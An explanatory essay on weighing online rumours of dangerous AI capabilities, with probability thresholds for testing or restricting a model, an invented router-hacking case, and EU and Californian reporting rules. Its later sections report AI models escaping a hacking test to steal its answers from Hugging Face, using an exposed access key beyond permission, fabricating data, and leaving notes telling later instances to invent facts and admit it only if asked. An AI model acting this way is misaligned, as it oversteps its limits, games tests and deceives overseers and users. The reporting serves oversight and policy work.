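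More recently, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of ratings to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts. An earlier study had found that analysts judged less consistently when the letter and the number conflicted, as in A5. Kelly and colleagues did not find this pattern when they used a different measure of error, and they suspect that the earlier result came from the scoring method. The wording of the question did affect the answers. Analysts thought E1 information was more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but they called the A5 information more trustworthy. An evaluator should therefore ask colleagues how likely a claim is to be true, not whether they trust the report. Participants saw only the codes, so people may behave differently when they have an actual report to read.

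Samet suggested replacing the two ratings with a single probability that a report is true. That would remove the confusion over words, but readers couldn't tell whether a low number came from a bad source or a strange claim. Recording the two ratings along with the probability avoids both problems.

The code can also lead to double counting. Its credibility scale covers how well a report fits what else is known, which is partly what a prior measures. An evaluator who starts from a low prior because such capabilities are rare, and then marks the claim "doubtful" for the same reason, has counted the rarity twice. In the six steps, rarity belongs in the prior. The content rating should reflect only the report itself, such as whether it specifies a version, includes a log and makes technical sense.

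### Why most alarms are false

An example with invented numbers shows how much the prior matters. Of 1,000 online claims about dangerous capabilities, 5 are true. A filter flags 80% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, so it flags 4 true claims and about 50 false ones. Only about 7% of the flagged claims are true.

The filter is 16 times as likely to flag a true claim as a false one, so a flag is strong evidence by the standards of social media. But false claims outnumber true ones by 199 to 1 at the start, so most flagged claims are still false. Passing the flagged claims through a second filter of the same quality would leave about three true claims and two or three false ones, if the two filters make their mistakes independently. However, nearly two of the five true claims would be lost.

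If 50 of the 1,000 claims were true instead of 5, about 46% of the flagged claims would be true. Nobody knows the real share of true claims, and it surely differs between kinds of claim. A sensible way to set a prior is therefore to start with the share that proved true in the most similar group of past claims that somebody has checked, then adjust it for what is known about the model. A claim that a model can do slightly more than its system card reports should get a much higher prior than a claim that it can do something no model has come close to doing.

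When a model has many users, the fact that somebody has posted a success is almost no evidence that the model has the capability. If 10,000 people try M on a hacking task, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of mistakenly reporting success, there is an 86% chance of at least one false report. Even if a true claim were certain to produce such a post, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.2. Useful evidence has to come from details that a mistaken or dishonest person would be unlikely to produce, such as a log that others can run again.

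### When to test and when to restrict

An action is worth taking if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. If the claim has probability *p*, the action costs *C*, and it would avert harm worth *H* if the claim is true, the rule is

act if *p* > *C* / *H*

In this illustration, responding to a true claim averts $5 million of harm. A $20,000 test is then worth running if the claim has more than a 0.4% chance of being true, while a $2 million restriction requires more than 40%. A claim flagged by the filter has about a 7% chance of being true, which justifies the test but not the restriction. The filter can be very valuable even though 93% of its alarms are false. Testing all 54 flagged claims would cost about $1.1 million and avert $20 million of harm, while testing all 1,000 claims would cost $20 million and avert $25 million.

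Medicine has used a similar rule since 1975. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes the therapeutic threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer defined as the probability of disease at which a doctor has no preference between treating a patient and not treating. The threshold is lower for a very ill patient because leaving the disease untreated would do more harm. By the same logic, a claim about attacks on hospital equipment justifies action at a lower probability than a claim about cheating in video games.

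The 0.4% threshold is too generous in one respect, because it assumes that the test is always right and that a fix with almost no downside follows. A test prevents no harm by itself, so it is worth running only if the result could change the decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer also worked out two thresholds for an imperfect test. It is best to do nothing below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat at once above the upper one.

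The same calculation works for a model. If the only remedy is the $2 million restriction, and the test detects a real capability 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time, the average gains are

test first: *p* × 0.8 × ($5m − $2m) − (1 − *p*) × 0.05 × $2m − $0.02m

restrict at once: *p* × $5m − $2m

Testing first is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 4.8%, and restricting at once is better than testing when *p* is above about 75%. The wide range between these thresholds is a good reason to test first if there is time. If half of the harm would happen before the test was finished, testing first would be the best choice only when *p* is between 24% and 42%. A temporary restriction during the test may then be better than any of the three options.

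The rule also doesn't specify whose costs count. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, note that the original medical version did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values. The problem is larger with AI, because the people who pay for a precaution are often not the people it protects. If a developer would bear $1 million of the $5 million harm, a $2 million restriction would cost the developer more than it saved them, even if the claim were certain. For society as a whole, the restriction would be worthwhile at any probability above 40%.

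### An invented report, from post to decision

On Monday morning someone posts on X, "M can hack any home router, my kid brother did it in ten minutes". By evening 400 accounts have repeated the claim. An evaluator has the same choices as before, a $20,000 test and a $2 million restriction.

Restating the claim shows that it omits which version of M was used, what tools it had, how many attempts were made, how old the router's software was, and whether older models could do the same.

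All 400 posts lead to one Reddit thread. A hobbyist had connected the current public version of M to a coding tool and had it try to break into her own router, which ran five-year-old software. M got in on the thirtieth attempt, after a weekend. The detail about the kid brother came from a joke in the comments.

The thread supports the claim that M broke into one outdated router. This is probably true but not very alarming, since attack programs for old routers are often already public. The evaluator needs to estimate the probability that M, with a coding tool, can break into routers with up-to-date software, which would be dangerous.

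The hobbyist has no record, so she gets an F. The content gets a 3, because the log includes the version and the commands but nothing about current software. The evaluator had already written down a prior of 2%, above the 0.5% in the filter example, because M did well on related tasks in its system card. The evaluator estimates a 40% chance of seeing a thread like this by now if the dangerous claim were true, and a 5% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises the probability from 2% to 14%. That is between 4.8% and 75%, so the evaluator orders the test.

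On Tuesday a sceptic announces that the story is "debunked" after describing a router to the free chat version of M, without tools, and getting useless general advice. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that unless a capability claim includes how the model was elicited, it is only a claim about a test setup, and this applies to claims of failure too. They also cite work by METR in which better elicitation made more difference than a newer model on some agentic tasks.

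The hobbyist succeeded once in 30 attempts. If that rate is typical, a single attempt with her tools would fail about 97% of the time if the dangerous claim were true, and every time if it were false. The sceptic's failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.97, which lowers the probability of the claim from 14.0% to 13.6%. The drop should be even smaller because he used no tools. His post is good evidence for a different claim, that the free chat version doesn't readily do this for someone who asks once.

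A test that finds no dangerous capability means more when the tester has tried as hard as an attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to run in-depth tests, using better prompts, extra training and tools, whenever early tests can't rule out a hazardous capability. The review gave the developer only 50% on this point because the developer had not shown that its efforts would match those of real attackers.

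The evaluator's team uses the hobbyist's version of M and her coding tool. At a success rate of one in 30, 48 attempts give an 80% chance of at least one success. The team makes 48 attempts on a router with current software and another 48 on one with the old software. The second set checks the setup, because if M couldn't repeat its known success, its failure on current software would be little evidence that it lacks the capability.

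By Thursday M has broken into the old router twice, both times through a flaw published years ago, but has failed every time on the current software. The probability that the dangerous claim is true drops to about 3%, below the 4.8% at which further testing would be worthwhile. The evaluator leaves the model unrestricted, records the version, tools and date, and plans to test again when the version or tools change. If M had succeeded on the current software, the probability would have risen to about 72%, and restricting the model would have been justified.

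The team should report that "this version of M, with this tool, failed in 48 attempts on current router software". Saying "M can't hack routers" would understate what M can do, and would be false for the old router.

### Objections to acting on weak signals

The priors and likelihood ratios are guesses, and critics can reasonably object that calculating with them only makes them look scientific. But someone who ignores the post, or restricts M on the spot, has also guessed how probable the claim is, without writing the guess down. Written guesses can be tested against one another. In the router example, any prior between about 0.6% and 27% leads to the same decision on Monday, to run the test, so two colleagues whose priors differ by a factor of ten may still agree on what to do. If their priors fall on different sides of a threshold, the calculation can't settle the disagreement, but it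 shows them which number to investigate. Over time, an organisation that records its estimates can also check whether about one in seven of the claims it rated 14% likely proved true.

Rumors of catastrophic capabilities are harder to weigh. If a restriction would avert $1 trillion of harm, the threshold for spending $2 million on it falls to 0.0002%, and almost any rumor about a pandemic weapon seems to meet it. But *H* is only the harm the restriction would avert, which may be far smaller than the harm the rumor describes. If attackers could use another model instead, restricting this one averts very little. More importantly, a vague rumor barely changes the probability, so a precaution worth taking at 0.0002% was almost certainly worth taking before anyone posted anything. Very large possible harms therefore justify permanent safeguards and regular tests, but only rarely a reaction to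 a particular post. The right extent of those safeguards may still be unclear, because nobody can reliably tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, and the answer may depend on the difference.

Somebody might also plant a false report to waste a tester's time or get a rival's model restricted, and a criminal might plant a report of failure to keep a working method from being noticed. An evaluator can account for this in the likelihood ratio. If the evaluator in the example thought that fakery raised the chance of seeing the thread from 5% to 20% when the claim was false, the ratio would drop from 8 to 2 and the probability that the claim was true would drop to about 4%, too low to justify a test. The best protection is to rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a result the tester can reproduce or a conversation the developer can find in its own records. With these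 numbers, only an extremely convincing fake would trigger a restriction without a test, so most successful fakes would cost $20,000 rather than $2 million. A thousand of them would still cost $20 million, so testers need a fixed budget and a way to choose among reports that doesn't depend on how often people have repeated them.

The last objection is that taking rumors seriously rewards the people who start them. An account that gets an official reply to a false claim gains followers and has a reason to post another. If this doubled the number of false claims in the filter example, the share of flagged claims that are true would fall from about 7% to 4%. Testers can avoid much of this by investigating quietly, ignoring popularity and giving public credit only for reports that include a version, a method and a log. In the router example, they would credit the hobbyist and not the account that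 made her thread go viral. Testers should still publish their results, because rumors also grow when the people who know more say nothing, but they can leave out the names of the accounts that spread the rumor to avoid giving them more attention.

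## What developers, evaluators and governments do with online reports

The evaluator in the router example was not required to look at the Reddit thread. In the European Union, however, large AI developers must track serious incidents involving their models. Many have also promised to monitor their models after release. But neither the EU's rules nor California's require a company to test a claim just because it is spreading online.

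### What the EU's rules require

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these companies must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

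The Act leaves the methods open, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Companies can follow the Code or show another way that they comply with the Act. According to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter from early 2026, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta had not signed, and xAI had signed only the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. That chapter deals with online material in three places.

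| Rule | What it covers | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Tracking and reporting serious incidents | Law for every provider of such a model |
| Code, Measure 3.5 | "Appropriate" post-market monitoring, meaning a developer's collection of information about a model after release | A commitment by signatories, but monitoring forums and social media is only one of eleven example methods |
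| Code, Measure 3.1 | Background research on a risk | A commitment by signatories, but open-source intelligence (research using public information) is only an example |
| Code, Measure 9.1 | Looking for serious incidents | A commitment to review other sources of information, with social media posts as one example |

Signatories must consider all eleven methods but don't have to use them all. A company that never looked at Reddit could probably still comply if it had other good sources, such as records of how customers use its model. Developers of open models have no such records for copies that people run on their own computers, so forums should matter more to them. The example mentions watching forums "for patterns of use" and not for claims about what a model can do, though the monitoring as a whole is supposed to cover capabilities.

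Signatories also write a Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include a change in the model's abilities, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, and evidence that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

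A viral post would not normally be enough to make a developer update its report on a model, but a test that confirmed the post could be. If M had broken into the router that ran current software, and its developer's report had assumed that it couldn't, the developer would probably have had to update the report. The same would apply if users found a new way of prompting that made an unchanged model much more dangerous, just as AI Dungeon's players found a way of prompting that made GPT-3 better at arithmetic.

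The Code sets no probability threshold for reasonable grounds, and it requires this kind of update only within "a reasonable amount of time". Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Office receives the full report, but the public may see only a summary, so someone whose post led to an update may never find out.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

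Independent experts can also alert the AI Office to possible risks. The European Commission appointed 60 of them to a scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give the facts and the reasons. It can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative, so an alert could start from a public post.

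The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to approve an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer. The vote checks the reasoning behind an alert and should keep out weak rumors, but the members may all have read the same thread, so their votes don't count as separate observations.

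The panel seems to have worked mainly by advising so far. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026) describes questions that the panel contributed to the AI Office's inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentions no qualified alert.

Those inquiries followed incidents that monitoring after release could have missed. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the models escaped from an internal hacking test through a previously unknown flaw, then attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers.

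The day after Hugging Face's announcement, the AI Office met the Code's signatories to discuss monitoring and other subjects. The Office explained how studying the use of released models could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). This approach is sensible, but a company can't use it to learn about an unreleased model.

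It is disputed whether the AI Act covers such escapes (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI had told the AI Office about that incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient and formally asked them, among other things, how they monitor the use of their models.

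### Developers' channels and early disclosure

Developers can hear from users directly. The Code's examples include anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). A private report has advantages over a viral post because the company can ask for the full log and look up the conversation in its own records, and the sender gains no followers by exaggerating. But outsiders can't see what the company does with the report.

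Companies can also look for problems that nobody has reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unexpected faults from how users respond to answers. This should work well for faults that annoy people immediately, but may work less well for faults they enjoy, such as the flattery that GPT-4o's users seemed to like at first.

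SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. In September 2026, the day after they published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It promised to publish more of what it finds and to set rules for reporting such behaviour.

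The company published the rules on 16 September, along with six reports covering the previous six months. *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes its aim to "expedite publishing misalignment reports following observation", even if it has not yet explained or fixed the behaviour. In one case, a model found an exposed access key on the internet and tried to use it to get government data. When that failed, it made up plausible numbers. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes during training that instructed later instances of itself to invent missing historical information and admit doing so only if asked.

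Early reports like these can start rumors as well as reduce them. Pearl's headline, "OpenAI Models Acted Out in Six Newly Disclosed Ways", leaves out that several of the cases happened in training, though the article includes this. One more retelling could turn the GPT-5.6 Sol case into "ChatGPT has orders to lie to you". Pearl also reports that an unreleased model wrote 27 summaries with instructions resembling jailbreaks, but not how many it wrote in total, so readers can't tell how common this was. Because OpenAI may publish before it knows the cause, other people will suggest their own.

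But silence doesn't prevent rumors if outsiders can find the evidence themselves, as they did on the wiki. An early statement at least gives people a dated original to compare with later versions. It also lets experts ask useful questions. After the Hugging Face incident, people including staff at OpenAI and its competitors publicly discussed questions such as how hard the test environment was to escape from and which instructions the models had received. Arnold and Llerena think the investigation will go much better because of this discussion.

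Nobody seems to have measured whether early disclosure leads to more or fewer false claims. It probably helps most when the company gives the model version, the setting and how many cases occurred out of the total, and says what it doesn't yet know. Misbehaviour reports are also easier to publish early than details of a dangerous capability, because those details could help attackers, as the companies argued about their cryptography findings in December.

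### Tests by outsiders and reports of flaws

An independent test can settle a claim much better than an argument about the developer's motives, and the UK's AI Security Institute showed with Claude Mythos Preview that it can sometimes follow within about a week. But testers need the right model. Under Measure 3.5, signatories promise an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

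- the most capable released version for the risk in question
- the version with the fewest safeguards
- the models' written reasoning, where it exists

Models that are no riskier than ones already assessed as safe are exempt. With this access, a tester can distinguish what a model can do from what its filters block.

The Code's signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing users' data or endangering the public. The company's disclosure procedure can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, or about six weeks. That is reasonable for fixing a flaw but too slow for correcting a claim that gets most of its attention on the first day. These promises cover independent external evaluators, so a hobbyist who tests a model at home probably can't rely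 on them.

Hobbyists still need somewhere to send what they find. People who find software flaws usually tell the maintainers first, but this is harder with AI because the same prompt may defeat the safeguards of several companies' models. Telling only one company leaves the others exposed, while attackers can immediately use a prompt posted on X. A coordinated system would pass one report to every company affected. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites Longpre et al. (2025) among studies of practical matters such as documentation, and notes that the designs of proposed reporting systems differ and sometimes conflict.

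One choice is how much detail to require in a report. Requiring a model version, a log and a method others can repeat would keep out many mistakes, but it would also exclude people who noticed something real and don't know how to document it. Accepting everything lets in too many bad reports, a problem familiar to the volunteers who sort through AI-written bug reports. A sensible compromise would be to accept brief reports but check the well-documented ones first.

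### Incident reporting in the United States

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that include incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act Reporting* describes a state website where members of the public can also report incidents confidentially. Someone who finds credible evidence of an incident on a forum can therefore report it to the state instead of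 reposting it.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Serious incidents that their model led to, or that they have good reason to suspect it led to | Critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm |
| First report due | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or sooner if there is imminent danger |
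| What the public sees | Summaries of Model Reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A state report on incidents, starting in 2027 |

The main weakness of SB 53 as an early-warning system is its definition of an incident, which all three states use. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of its four categories require actual harm, which governments would often hear about anyway. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to escape its developer's control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

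Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face attack arguably did not meet the definition, partly because a break-in with limited damage falls far short of a catastrophe. A post claiming that a model can do something dangerous would be even further from meeting it. They would prefer companies to report anything likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected abilities in biology and hacking. This would produce earlier warnings but also many more reports for officials to read, so Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping most reports short and the deadlines relaxed.

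According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and even the versions for the legislature and governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. This secrecy makes companies more willing to report, but it leaves people discussing an incident online with little to check their claims against.

The law may change. In August OpenAI itself called for stronger safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September the governor ordered state agencies to recommend measures including broader incident reporting and compulsory independent checks (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state published next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These plans are not yet law. Moses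 notes that new Californian laws usually take effect the following January, and that a federal task force is targeting the state's AI laws in court.

### Counting criminals' adverts

Benoît Dupont, the criminologist whose team studied 21 criminal forums, has proposed using online claims more systematically. He told Help Net Security that researchers could measure what share of the malicious products on forums, markets and Telegram channels are advertised as using AI. If the share passed certain thresholds, they could say with more confidence that AI-assisted crime was moving from an experimental to an industrial phase. Sellers would be unlikely to leave out the claim because it helps them compete.

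Using a share instead of a count corrects for the size of the market. If 20 of 200 adverts mention AI one year and 40 of 400 the next, the number has doubled but the share is still 10%, so AI has not become a more common selling point. The share could still mislead. It would rise if sellers added "AI-powered" to old products, and it might fall if AI became so ordinary that sellers stopped mentioning it.

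Dupont's caveat that advertising doesn't mean adoption is therefore essential. He also suggests watching signs of actual use, such as victims' scam reports, intercepted phishing messages and the rate of new accounts on platforms that fraudsters use. If AI adverts doubled while these stayed flat, the adverts would mostly be marketing. If both rose, adoption would be more likely, though scams can also increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

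### Whether to monitor at all

Supporters of systematic monitoring argue that someone should be doing it before harm occurs. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and asked for a dedicated team. Users also try far more things than any test team can, and some will find abilities or faults that the developer missed.

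Others would wait for controlled tests, and Cal Newport gave similar advice about companies' claims. Two cases support this approach. WEB-RADR's search for drug side effects in social media had poor results, and policy papers cited uncontrolled chatbot experiments as evidence about biological weapons. But the results of controlled tests can take months to appear. The Active Site trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and its results came out the following February, when newer models were already available.

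These two groups disagree less than it seems, because "acting" can mean running a test or restricting a model, and the threshold rule requires much less evidence for a test. Someone who insists on controlled tests before a restriction can still use a forum post to choose what to test. The groups mainly disagree about how to divide money and attention, since checking posts takes time away from planned tests and nobody knows which would reveal more dangerous capabilities.

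A third group, which includes Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, worries that talk of dangerous models helps the companies that sell them. An official inquiry into a frightening claim can work as free advertising and draw attention away from ordinary failures such as poor security. This is a good reason not to let companies' announcements decide what gets investigated, but a weaker reason to ignore users, who often post about failures that companies would rather keep quiet. The researchers who found the agents' posts on the German wiki, for example, weren't helping OpenAI's marketing. A monitoring team could answer much of the objection by giving reports of failures the same attention as reports of new capabilities, and by publishing results instead of announcing investigations.

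### The privacy cost

Many people who discuss pathogens or hacking online are students, researchers or hobbyists, and a program that monitors forums for dangerous capabilities would collect their posts too. Suppose it scans the posts of a million people, 20 of whom are planning an attack. If it flags 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent people, about 1,000 innocent people would be flagged, making up more than 98% of everyone flagged.

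Heavy monitoring could reduce ordinary users' privacy more than that of criminals, who are the people most worth watching but also the best at hiding. The forum members in Dupont's study advised one another to leave out identifying details and rotate accounts, while ordinary users often post under a name that others can trace. Monitoring could also weaken the evidence it collects, because a hobbyist who fears a call from the police may stop posting logs.

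Analysing a company's records of private conversations is more intrusive than reading public posts, so the Code's examples suggest privacy-preserving ways to do it. The example about forums has no such condition, though the EU's privacy laws still apply. A monitoring team can intrude less on privacy by collecting claims instead of profiles. To decide whether to test M on a router, it needs the model version, the method and the log, but usually not the poster's name. It could also stay out of invitation-only chat servers and delete posts once it has checked them. Investigating a particular person for a crime is a job for the police and needs separate legal authority.
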